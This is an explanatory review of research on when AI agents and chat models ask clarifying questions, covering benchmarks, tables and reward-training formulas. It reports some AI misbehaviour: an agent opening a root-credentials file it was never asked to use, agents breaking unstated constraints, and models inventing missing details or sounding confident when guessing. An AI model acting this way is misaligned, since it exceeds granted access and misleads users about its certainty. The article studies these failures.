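| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% → 72% | 12% | 69% → 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% → 65% | 0% | 73% → 72% |

The same model could ask questions often in one setting and rarely in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of its attempts at tool-use tasks but 11% of its attempts at coding. GPT-5.2 gained 22 points on coding by asking, so the other models probably failed to ask useful questions there. GPT-5.2 was less efficient on tool use, where it asked about twice as many questions per attempt as Claude Opus 4.5 for nearly the same gain.

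Agents can also adjust to how busy the user is. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting alongside, waiting to answer, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. It asked the first user 266 questions and the second 124, but with the second it still kept about two-thirds of the improvement in its average score. This suggests that it dropped the less valuable questions first, though it dropped some useful ones too.

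### Missing goals, context and constraints

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of gap in the same 48 computer tasks. Each task had a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which one of the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints (what the agent must not do) was ambiguous or missing. If the complete task is to count the lines in a file, the version with an ambiguous goal asks for a suitable summary of the file, and the version with a missing goal names the file without specifying what to produce.

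Five models attempted every version in each of four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools and manage the information it receives, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeds if the agent completes the task and obeys every constraint in the complete version, including any that its instructions omitted.

Nobody answered the agents' questions. Huang and colleagues instead estimated the effect of an answer by replacing the result of any run that contained a question with the average result for the same task, model and harness under complete instructions. For each run, the estimate is

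(1 − C)J + CF

where C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 otherwise, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise, and F is the success rate with complete instructions. This is generous to asking, because it assumes that a single question recovers everything that was missing.

| Gap | Asked | Completed the task | Obeyed the constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
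| None | not given | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | not applicable |
| Ambiguous goal | 13.2% | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 11.7% | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 5.8% | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

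Agents ask most often when the goal is missing, probably because they soon get stuck without one. When constraints were missing, agents completed tasks as often as they did with full instructions, but they broke a rule in 95% of runs and asked a question in only 5%. Questions would have helped, since the estimates suggest that about 65% of the runs in which an agent asked a question would have succeeded if it had received an answer.

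Some of the agents' violations are hard to excuse, even though nobody had stated the rule they broke. When asked to create a storage bucket, GLM-5.3 read a file of root credentials, which give full control of an account, in all three runs where the rule was left out and in none of the runs where it was included. A new employee would probably ask before opening such a file.

Pu and colleagues use "constraint" differently, to cover details such as what counts as a "top" customer. Asking about a missing constraint raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate on tool-use tasks from 37% to 78%. An agent that has to list the top customers must choose a measure, so it has a reason to notice that none was specified, but nothing in the task prompts it to ask whether it may open a file.

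Agents were also more likely to ask about a missing goal than an ambiguous one, and the estimated benefit of an answer was large enough that ambiguous goals, rather than missing ones, led to worse results. Pu and colleagues noticed something similar when they replaced details with vague phrases. Given a phrase like "the file", agents often confidently assumed they knew which file it meant, whereas deleting the phrase could make the gap more obvious.

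When context was missing, agents searched for it and used about 174,000 tokens per run on average, compared with 107,000 when instructions were complete, but they still succeeded far less often. They probably used some of those tokens to compare data sources, when a user could have chosen one in a few seconds.

How often agents asked clarifying questions depended heavily on the harness. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47% of its runs in the NullClaw harness and 3% in OpenClaw. An ask rate measured in one harness may therefore not reliably predict how often the same model asks in another product.

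### Never asking

Search agents answer difficult questions by chaining facts from many web searches, so one wrong guess can misdirect the rest of the search. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduced DiscoBench to test whether these agents ask for help. It has 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, containing 463 unclear points. About a quarter of these points are factual errors in the question, and the others are mostly descriptions that fit several people, things or versions. At each point, the agent can ask a simulated user for a clue that resolves it.

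When the eleven models were not warned that questions might be unclear, they asked between 0.07 and 0.84 clarifying questions per task, although the tasks had an average of 2.2 unclear points. The best model answered 43% of the tasks correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 41% correctly, compared with 81% when the questions were unambiguous, so the difficulty of searching explains only part of its errors.

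Tao and colleagues also looked at what agents did at 146 of the unclear points. Agents that searched and then asked got past the point 93.4% of the time on average, compared with 56.5% for agents that guessed without much searching and 51.9% for agents that searched repeatedly and then guessed. If these rates held at each step, an agent that guessed without much searching at three unclear points would get past all three about 18% of the time, while one that searched and then asked each time would do so about 81% of the time.

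According to Tao and colleagues, an agent that keeps searching has often already found several candidates, and more searching can't reveal which one the user means. This is plausible, but the low pass rate doesn't prove that the extra searches did harm. Agents probably search longest at the hardest points, where they would be more likely to guess wrong anyway.

Qwen3.6-Max asked the fewest questions, but Tao and colleagues rated about 95% of them as correct, so its main problem was that it rarely chose to ask. A prompt that warned about ambiguity raised average accuracy across ten models only from 28.6% to 33.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 asked nearly twice as many questions with the warning, but its accuracy fell by a percentage point.

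### Stopping too soon

Other agents ask a few good questions and then stop before they have what they need. *Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studied this in agents that turn ordinary requests into SQL, a language for querying databases. A request to "rank the products", for example, doesn't specify what to rank them by or in which order. The agent can explore the database, question a simulated user, and submit a query when it is ready.

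The main test used 171 requests with an average of 3.6 ambiguities each. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 22.8% of the requests correctly in a single turn and 74.3% when it could ask questions, but it asked about only 2.6 of the ambiguities per request on average. When Li and colleagues told it how many questions to ask, its accuracy was 64.9% with two questions and 88.9% with ten.

The extra eight questions therefore added about three percentage points each. Under the basic rule, they are worth asking only if the user would accept one more question to raise the chance of a right answer by three percentage points. Many were poor questions. With a target of ten, the agent asked an average of 2.9 about things that didn't matter and 1.8 that the user couldn't answer.

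To improve the agent's questioning, Li and colleagues told it to explore the database, list its questions in order of importance, and then ask them. It planned 4.1 questions on average but asked only 3.3. After a few replies, it often became confident enough to write the query without asking the rest. The agent had already identified the ambiguities behind those unasked questions and planned to raise them, so this failure differs from the search agents' silence.

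One remedy, PlanPool, stores the agent's list of questions outside the model's own text. The agent can add questions or explicitly drop ones it no longer needs, but it can't submit a query until the list is empty.

| Method | Correct queries | Ambiguities asked about | Wrong, with an ambiguity not asked about | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides freely | 74.3% | 73.9% | 17.0% | 2.3 |
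| Prompt to plan questions | 79.5% | 80.8% | 10.5% | 3.3 |
| PlanPool | 81.3% | 87.5% | 8.2% | 4.2 |

PlanPool covered more ambiguities than the other methods on all three datasets but had only a modest effect on accuracy. On a second dataset, it got 67.1% of queries right, the same as an agent that decided freely and slightly fewer than the agent prompted to plan. Li and colleagues argue that a correct query is still unsatisfactory if it rests on an assumption the agent never checked. Whether it is depends on how safe the assumption was. If almost everyone who asks for a ranking of products by sales wants the best sellers first, asking about the order would waste time.

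Showing the agent the whole database at the start made it ask fewer questions, and its accuracy fell to 69.6%. Wikipedia passages similarly made Su and Cardie's chat models ask fewer questions.

### Asking about facts that do not matter

An agent can also ask many questions and learn the wrong things. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 tasks in which agents plan deliveries, staff rotas and similar work. In each task, a simulated operator knows facts that are missing from the agent's records. In one, the operator knows that vehicle 1 has to be back at the depot by 10:00, while the records allow until 11:40.

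Because these are optimisation problems, a program can calculate how much each fact matters. It gives every plan a loss of 0 if the plan is the best possible, 1 if nobody could carry it out, and something in between if it works but is worse than the best. The regret from not knowing a fact is

regret = min over plans x of max(loss of x without the fact, loss of x with the fact)

This is the loss of the safest plan, the one whose loss in the worse of the two cases is smallest. It is zero if one plan is best in both cases, as when both Jungle Book films have the same studio. Unlike the value of information, it needs no probabilities, because it depends only on the worse case.

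A fact can affect the result without affecting the decision. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit but doesn't change the best blend, so an agent that knows the other facts gains nothing by asking about it. The price of maltose does change the blend. Many of the facts that change the plan have a "twin", a similar fact that doesn't. For example, vehicle 1's deadline changes the plan, but its twin, the requirement that vehicle 2 be back by 10:40, does not.

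| Model | Questions per task | First plans that can't work | Loss of first plan | Loss when told every fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

When the agents had every fact from the start, only 5 to 28% of their plans were impossible to carry out. Most of the loss therefore came from missing information, though DeepSeek and GLM also had trouble with planning. GLM asked almost no questions. Before submitting their first plan, the other three models uncovered 39 to 52% of the relevant facts, meaning those that changed the plan, and 32 to 41% of the twins, which did not. On the larger tasks, they learned twins at least as often as relevant facts. GPT-6.1 Sol learned only 37% of the relevant facts on those tasks, despite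 asking 11.2 questions per task.

Some of these apparently useless questions were probably sensible. Before asking when vehicle 2 has to be back, the agent doesn't know that the answer is 10:40, and an earlier deadline might have changed the plan. Whether a question is worth asking depends on all the answers it might get, but the benchmark labels a fact only by its true value. Even a perfect planner would therefore uncover some twins, so the small gap makes the agents' choice of questions look worse than it was.

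The operator also answers only questions about specific things, such as a particular vehicle. It reveals nothing in response to a general question like "Any other constraints?", because otherwise an agent could get all the facts at once. This makes the test harder but less realistic, since a real dispatcher would probably answer such a question by saying that vehicle 1 has to be back early. However, Tang and colleagues based the simulated operator's replies on those of real people, who often rejected a wrong plan without explaining why.

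### Finding out which task the user wants

All these scores depend partly on how well an agent does the work once it has the facts. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure only whether a model finds out what the user wants. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state and has to infer it from what it observes. Here the hidden part is the user's real task and how clearly the user has worked it out. The model sees only the conversation, and at each turn it can talk to the user or start the task.

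The tasks come from shopping, professional work and computing. In one task, the simulated user wants a particular toy excavator but begins with "I need something to keep him busy". After each turn, the model ranks 15 possible tasks in a separate conversation, and only one is correct. The main score is how often the model ranks the correct task first when it decides to start work. Random guessing would score about 7%.

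When the opening request was vague, 14 models averaged 22.0% on shopping tasks, 27.6% on professional work and 32.2% on computing. When they were told what to buy, they scored between 81 and 88% on the shopping tasks. Dai and colleagues turned the models' reasoning off or to its lowest setting, so these scores may understate what the models can do.

Dai and colleagues report that people scored 48% in the same setting and outperformed every model. Some individual results don't fit that claim. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61% on computing, Qwen3.5-35B 54% on shopping, and GLM-5.1 52% on computing. But the best average over the three areas was 38%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro, so people may still be ahead overall.

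GPT-5.4 began work after an average of 1 to 2.5 turns in every area and gained little information from the conversations. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, conversed for six to nine turns and became more certain about what the user wanted, but it identified the right product only 16% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-5.4.

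## Why training on single turns with one correct answer discourages questions

Chat models seldom ask about ambiguous questions, and agents often start work before they know what the user wants. A common explanation blames the way developers train them. The argument has four steps:

1. Most training problems have an answer key with one correct answer.
2. The model gets a single reply. If it asks a question, nobody responds, the attempt ends, and the question scores as a wrong answer.
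3. Training makes replies that score below average less likely.
4. The habit of answering carries over to ambiguous requests.

The first three steps largely describe how RLVR works, so the argument depends mostly on the fourth. Most RLVR problems are meant to be clear, and a clarifying question about a clear problem is over-asking, so penalising it is fair. A model could respond to the penalty by asking only about ambiguous requests. The explanation works only if the penalty makes the model less willing to ask in general, even when a request is ambiguous.

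### What a question scores

Suppose a training set contains "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" and the answer key has only "Scarlett Johansson". A model that assigns a probability of 0.7 to the question being about the 2016 film scores 0.7 on average if it answers for that film and 0 if it asks which film. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than a question.

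Under the basic rule for when to ask, a question that gets no reply only interrupts the user, because the model can still fall back on its best guess. In single-turn training, a model that asks also loses the chance to guess. A wrong answer has no penalty beyond scoring zero, so the scoring gives the model no incentive to be careful. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes this as the standard design for short factual questions, with a score of one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or an expression of uncertainty.

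One common way to train on such scores is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts each problem several times, and a formula compares the score of each attempt with those of the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

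Suppose the model attempts the snake question five times. It answers Scarlett Johansson twice and Sterling Holloway twice, and once it asks which film the user means. The scores are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.49. Each Johansson attempt gets an advantage of +1.22, and each of the other three gets −0.82. Training discourages those three equally, even though Holloway is the right answer for the 1967 film and asking which film the user meant could have led to the right name for either.

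The size of the penalty depends on how often the model's guesses match the key. If a share m of the attempts are right, each attempt that scores zero has an advantage of −√(m/(1 − m)). With four guesses and one question, this gives:

| Right guesses | Advantage of a right guess | Advantage of the question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.00 | −0.50 |
| 2 | +1.22 | −0.82 |
| 3 | +0.82 | −1.22 |
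| 4 | +0.50 | −2.00 |

GRPO therefore penalises a clarifying question most when the model would probably have guessed the stored answer. This makes sense for a clear problem, but when the problem is ambiguous, the model may be likely to guess the answer only because its usual interpretation matches that of the person who wrote it.

When every attempt in a group scores zero, the group gives no training signal. *S-GRPO* (2026) describes how this can stall training on specialised visual tasks, where a model may never produce an answer that passes a strict checker. Similarly, if none of the attempts asks a question, this training neither penalises asking nor teaches the model to do it.

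GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on only 0.3% of the ambiguous questions in Su and Cardie's test. At that rate, only about one in 67 groups of five sampled responses would contain a clarifying question. If a model already asks this rarely when RLVR begins, RLVR can't be the main reason that it doesn't ask, and a reward for asking would have few clarifying questions to reinforce.

### Changing the reward

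The best test of the argument is to train the same model with different rewards. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this with GRPO on factual questions. Its two-level reward was +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, which produces the same advantages as scores of 1 and 0. Its three-level reward was the same except that "I don't know" scored 0. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four sets of questions answered from memory.

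| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Imitating the stored answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% |
| GRPO, two-level reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| GRPO, three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

With the two-level reward, the model stopped abstaining. Its share of right answers rose by about 5 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by about 10. With the three-level reward, it abstained on almost half of the questions and got nearly as many right as it had before training. Both cases used the same model and algorithm, which is strong evidence that the scoring caused the difference. The model also stopped abstaining when it was trained to imitate the stored answers, so reinforcement learning isn't necessary for the effect.

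Wei and colleagues measured admissions of ignorance, not clarifying questions. A two-level reward treats them identically, though, so it should discourage both.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found a similar effect in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* with an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO compares each attempt with a predicted score instead of with a group of attempts. They trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. On school problems that people had made unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct said "I don't know" 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models said it at most 1% of the time after training.

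Shi and colleagues give the example of a problem in which someone writes consecutive positive integers, starting at 1, on a blackboard and erases one, leaving an average of 35 7/17. The model has to find the erased number, which is 7. When Shi and colleagues deleted the fact that the integers start at 1, a model with the standard training silently assumed that there were 18 integers and answered 37.

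Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a point, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on unanswerable school problems from 8% to 85%. Its accuracy on ordinary school problems fell from 90% to 85%. A smaller model specialised in mathematics abstained on only 4% of the unanswerable problems after training on the same mixture, but on about 90% when unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training. How often a model abstains therefore seems to depend a good deal on how often training rewards it for abstaining.

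The study counted a model as abstaining only if its final answer used the exact words "I don't know". A model that explained what was missing and asked for it would have counted as failing to abstain. If training changed how models phrase their doubts, the fall from 30% to 8% may overstate the drop in their willingness to express them.

GRPO doesn't always discourage questions. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model must identify which thing a speaker means, and the conversation continues after it asks a question. Models trained with GRPO kept asking questions in every run, although one stopped asking second questions.

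But letting an attempt continue may not be enough. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) describes a search agent trained with a reward based on the final answer. Within 100 training steps, the share of runs with no searches rose from 0.5% to 100%, and accuracy fell from 26% to 22%. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, but it shows that an agent can stop gathering information even when searching doesn't end the attempt.

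### Whether the habit spreads

Shi and colleagues also provide evidence that reluctance to abstain spreads from one subject to others. Their standard training used only mathematics, but it made models less likely to say "I don't know" to unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Adding unanswerable mathematics problems to the training had the opposite effect, raising the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct said "I don't know" to the factual questions from 9% to 99%. A rate that high could mean that the model had begun to refuse factual questions in general, which the tests can't rule out because all the answerable questions were about mathematics.

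The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training Beam on customer service and personal assistant tasks, some of which required it to get missing details from a simulated user. Beam then began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations. To stop this, its developers added penalties to its preference training, including one for "clarifying instead of answering", and the model asked fewer questions.

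Beam's training shows that a model trained to ask questions on some tasks can start asking them on others, and that developers sometimes discourage questions on purpose. Penalizing the model for clarifying instead of answering presumably spared users some pointless questions. But such a penalty will also discourage useful questions unless the grader can identify when the model needs an answer from the user.

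### Preference training

Preference training can also discourage questions, for similar reasons, even though it has no answer key. Raters usually see a conversation and several candidates for the next reply. If one candidate is "Scarlett Johansson" and the other is "Do you mean the 1967 film or the 2016 one?", the question looks like a delay next to what seems to be a complete answer. The rater doesn't see the better answer that the question would have led to. The rater may also have no particular film in mind, and so not realise that the first reply could be wrong.

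Zhang, Knox and Choi speculate that chat models assume one interpretation because they are trained on single turns, and that raters may come to prefer "complete but presumptuous answers". They propose having raters judge a question after seeing how the conversation continues, which is a way to test the idea.

Some indirect support comes from reward models, which developers train to predict raters' preferences and then use to score replies. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested these models by adding expressions of doubt to right and wrong answers. A good reward model should lower the score of a right answer when doubt is added and raise the score of a wrong one. All the reward models tested scored wrong answers significantly higher without the doubt. A language model trained on such scores would learn to sound sure even when it is guessing. The experiment did not cover clarifying questions,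 which might score better than expressions of doubt because they at least help the user.

The most direct evidence about questions comes from a 2023 study by Shaikh and colleagues, which examined UltraFeedback, a widely used set of preferences supplied by a language model. Questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the dispreferred ones. This gap is far too large to be chance in a dataset of that size, but it covers every kind of question, including offers such as "Would you like an example?" It also doesn't prove that the questions made the replies less preferred, because weaker models may have asked more of them.

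Shaikh and colleagues then trained Mistral 7B to test the effect of such data. They first fine-tuned it on example conversations, then trained it on the UltraFeedback preferences. They saved ten versions of the model during each stage and had each one write the supporter's messages in the emotional support conversations described earlier. They then measured how well each version matched the human supporters in when it asked clarifying questions.

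Supervised fine-tuning had no clear effect on this agreement. During preference training, agreement fell as training steps increased, with a correlation of −0.78 (−1 would be a perfectly steady decline).

However, the model did not ask fewer clarifying questions after preference training. They made up 0.47% of its messages before the training and 0.93% afterwards, compared with 3.05% for the human supporters. Both of the model's figures are so low that the difference could easily be chance, and so few questions also make the agreement scores unreliable. Follow-up questions fell from 20% of messages to 16%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that preference training didn't teach the model when to ask than that it stopped the model from asking.

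A second comparison used Llama models trained on human preferences. Clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see" became 7% less frequent on average after one form of preference training and 12% after another. This fits the argument better, but the averages don't show how much of the decline came from clarifying questions.

### Comparing the stages of training

Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the stage at which training might discourage questions. They used AbstentionBench, which combines 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. They tested Tülu 3, a series built on a Llama 3.1 base model, whose developers released a version after each of the three usual stages of training.

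The benchmark's six groups of questions include ones with false premises, ones with no known answer, ones where the user's intent is unclear, and ones that lack a needed fact. For most groups, abstention improved during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then got worse during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

The fall after RLVR matches the argument's prediction, since the Tülu developers trained the model on mathematics and on instructions that a program could check. Kirichenko and colleagues found the same pattern in the larger, 70-billion-parameter version.

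On questions with a missing fact, however, abstention fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before the model had received any reward. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data contained too few such questions. If so, the cause is much the same as in RLVR, because a model trained only on complete problems with complete answers learns to give an answer. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, training Llama to imitate stored answers removed all abstention, which is consistent with this explanation. Neither RLVR nor rewards in general can therefore fully explain the loss of abstention on questions with a missing fact, where asking for clarification would be most useful.

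Later training stages may not undo what a model learns from examples. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traced other habits that Tülu 3 had picked up in supervised fine-tuning. Preference training and RLVR strengthened some and weakened others in ways the researchers couldn't predict, but generally didn't remove them.

OLMo 3, another openly documented model, showed a different pattern from Tülu. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) tested how reliably OLMo 3 states facts after each of the same three training stages. The model refused more often after preference training, and RLVR further increased the share of its claims that the evidence supported. These results don't contradict the Tülu results, because the test used factual writing rather than incomplete requests, but they show that a model can become more reliable during RLVR. The effect of each stage probably depends on the examples and rewards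 that the developers chose.

### Reasoning models

Developers often use RLVR to train reasoning models, so these models are an obvious place to look for its effects. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1, with the ordinary chat models that developers had built them from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-32B. On average, the reasoning models abstained 24% less. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, where they answered complete questions better than the chat models did.

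Some of these questions should have been easy to reject. Kirichenko and colleagues made many of them by deleting everything before the final question. Doing this to the problem about Janet's eggs would leave only "How many does she have left?" The reasoning models often invented the missing details.

The comparison is limited evidence about RLVR because neither model went through RLVR when it was converted into a reasoning model. Both learned by imitating reasoning that other models had written. They may have picked up a habit that those models learned through RLVR, or the examples may have contained too few incomplete problems. The test also stopped the models after about 4,000 tokens of reasoning and then required a final answer, which might have pushed them towards a definite one.

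The reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than the final answers did. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for correct answers bias models towards confident replies. Such a bias would also explain why the models Gu and colleagues tested often noticed that information was missing but answered anyway.

But reasoning may make models worse at recognising questions with no determinate answer, even without any special training. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) varied how much reasoning a prompt asked for. Models recognised 77.1% of these questions when they answered directly, 66.5% when told to reason briefly, and 62.1% when told to reason at the greatest length. Most of the drop appeared with brief reasoning. Accuracy on the comparison questions hardly changed. Perhaps a model that works on a problem for longer has more chances to find an assumption that makes the problem solvable.

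Kirichenko and colleagues found a related pattern when they let s1.1 do more reasoning. Its accuracy rose, but it abstained about as often on one set of mathematics problems and less often on another. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

Studies disagree about whether reasoning makes models ask more clarifying questions. Madge and colleagues found that prompting an older model to reason made it ask more questions in Minecraft conversations. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), which tests models on incomplete programming requests, turning on reasoning did not generally increase the number of questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer. Reasoning did produce more working code, which suggests that it helped models carry out an interpretation once they had chosen one. Ta and colleagues concluded that models don't need an explicit reasoning mode to clarify requests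 well.

The 24% figure covers every way of withholding a definite answer, so it doesn't measure a fall in ask rates. The reasoning models in the comparison are also old and differ from the best current ones in size and training.

### Rewarding a model for stopping

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with both ordinary chat models and people. They asked 126 people to label questions as answerable or "Not definitively answerable", then to give the answer or explain what was missing. They excluded participants who failed an attention check, which left 83. These participants recognised unanswerable questions at a rate well above chance, though less reliably than answerable ones, and spent about as long on each kind.

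The models came in six pairs, each with a reasoning version and an ordinary one. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the models to abstain and stop reasoning if it was. Even so, the reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the ordinary models were better at abstaining. The reasoning models also did worse than the people, though this comparison is a little unfair because the people chose between two labels after seeing examples of both, whereas the models had to decide to abstain while writing a free reply.

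On unanswerable questions, the models usually mentioned that something was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning. They often spent the rest trying to answer anyway, for instance by estimating the number of students on a typical campus.

Tsvilodub and colleagues designed a reward, called SURE, to make models stop at that point. If the reasoning has n sentences and sentence k is the first to mention the missing information, the reward is

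reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

where accuracy is 1 for a right answer to a complete question or for abstaining on an incomplete one, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model notices in sentence 5 that the dog's weight is missing and eventually abstains. If it writes 20 sentences, the reward is 0.625. If it stops after sentence 6, the reward is 0.92. A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the problem later, but the trained models mostly wrote less instead.

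The researchers trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, on data in which about 60% of the questions were unanswerable. For comparison, they also used a reward for accuracy alone and one that added a penalty for length.

| Reward | Tokens of reasoning on unanswerable questions | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1,261 | not applicable |
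| Accuracy alone | 1,170 | −2 points |
| Accuracy and length penalty | 243 | −9 points |
| SURE | 591 | −3 points |

SURE improved abstention by 14.7% on average and made the models' reasoning 44% shorter across both kinds of question. The length penalty cut more text but reduced accuracy more. How well these methods work for larger models is unknown.

The reward for accuracy alone is the most informative about why models don't ask. It also improved abstention, although it scored a single reply against a fixed answer key and did nothing to shorten the reasoning. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues, similar rewards eliminated or nearly eliminated abstention. The main difference is that here the key gave credit for abstaining, and abstaining was the correct answer to most of the training questions. Single-turn reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model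 to abstain, as long as abstaining is sometimes correct.

Training on single turns with one correct answer is not well suited to teaching a model to ask questions. If a dog owner asks for a dose but leaves out the dog's weight, "I don't know" and "How much does she weigh?" earn the same accuracy reward, even though only the question can lead to the dose.

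## Judging a reply by how the conversation turns out

If training lets the conversation continue after a question, "How much does she weigh?" can earn credit for the dose that the owner's reply makes possible. A training program can score any reply this way by simulating what might happen next and averaging the results:

value of a reply = average score of the conversations that follow it

REVOIR, the method that simulates a question before asking it, makes a similar estimate each time a user sends a request. A model trained on such scores can later ask or answer without simulating anything.

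### One question, several users

Zhang, Knox and Choi call their version double-turn preferences, because a rater judges the model's first turn after seeing its second. Suppose three people ask "Who played Annie?", and each means a different film, from 1982, 1999 or 2014. The model writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer as candidate replies. A simulated user answers each question as each person would, and the model then gives each person a final answer. A candidate's score is the share of people who get the answer they wanted.

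Three of the candidates might do as follows.

| First reply | 1982 user hears | 1999 user hears | 2014 user hears | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Quvenzhané Wallis" | Wallis (wrong) | Wallis (wrong) | Wallis | 1/3 |
| "Which year's film do you mean?" | Aileen Quinn | Aileen Quinn (wrong) | Wallis | 2/3 |
| "Do you mean a film or the stage show?" | Wallis (wrong) | Wallis (wrong) | Wallis | 1/3 |

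The question about the stage show doesn't help, because all three people reply "a film". It ties with the direct answer, and the direct answer wins ties, so a question wins only if it helps someone. The question about the year wins even though the model gets the 1999 film wrong. If the model knew only the 2014 cast, that question would also score 1/3 and lose. The score therefore depends on both the question and what the model can do with the user's reply.

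The three people count equally because AmbigQA doesn't record how common each reading is. If nine in ten people who ask about Annie mean the 2014 film, the question about the year would help very few of them, but it would still win by the same margin.

The rankings produce pairs of replies, each with a preferred reply a and a rejected reply b. Zhang, Knox and Choi train on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training that minimises

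loss = −log σ(β[log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))])

Here π is the probability that the model now gives to a reply, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. The algorithm is the same as in ordinary preference training, and only the way of choosing the preferred reply has changed.

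Raters could answer the clarifying questions themselves. In the experiments, a small trained model simulated users during training and GPT-4 simulated them during testing, so that the model being tested couldn't succeed just by learning patterns in one simulator's answers.

### Results on factual questions

Zhang, Knox and Choi trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on AmbigQA. The table shows the F1 of the users' final answers across all test questions.

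| Training | Model turns | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 1 | 21.4 | 24.7 | 21.4 |
| Always asks, after imitating examples | 2 | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, single-turn preferences | 2 | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, double-turn preferences | 2 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses, after imitating examples | 1.1 to 1.4 | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
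| Chooses, double-turn preferences | 1.6 | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Double-turn preferences beat single-turn ones by 4.4 to 5.6 points, which the paper describes as a gain of 4 to 5%. Both methods ranked the same candidate questions and used the same algorithm. The single-turn rankings came from Starling, a reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies, which had no access to the stored answers. The double-turn method checked every outcome against those answers, so some of the gain may come from using them rather than from looking ahead.

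Asking also helped on unambiguous questions, which had only one stored answer. Llama 3's F1 on them rose from 31 when it answered directly to 43 when it always asked. Zhang, Knox and Choi take this as a sign that clarifying questions help models recover correct answers in general. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4, which played the user, could see the target answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still strongly hint at it. Real users usually couldn't give such hints, because they wouldn't know the answer.

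The models that could choose between asking and answering scored well below the ones that always asked. In the table, each extra question added about 17 to 24 points of F1. The hints probably inflate these gains, but if the gains held for real users, asking every time would make sense unless the burden on the user of each question offset about a fifth of the value of a right answer.

The researchers tested judgement more directly by measuring whether the model answered immediately when the question was unambiguous and its first answer would have been right. The paper reports a 3% improvement over existing methods. With Llama 2, the model was right 61.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% for a prompt that made it reason about ambiguity first and 57.7% for a separate model trained to decide when to ask.

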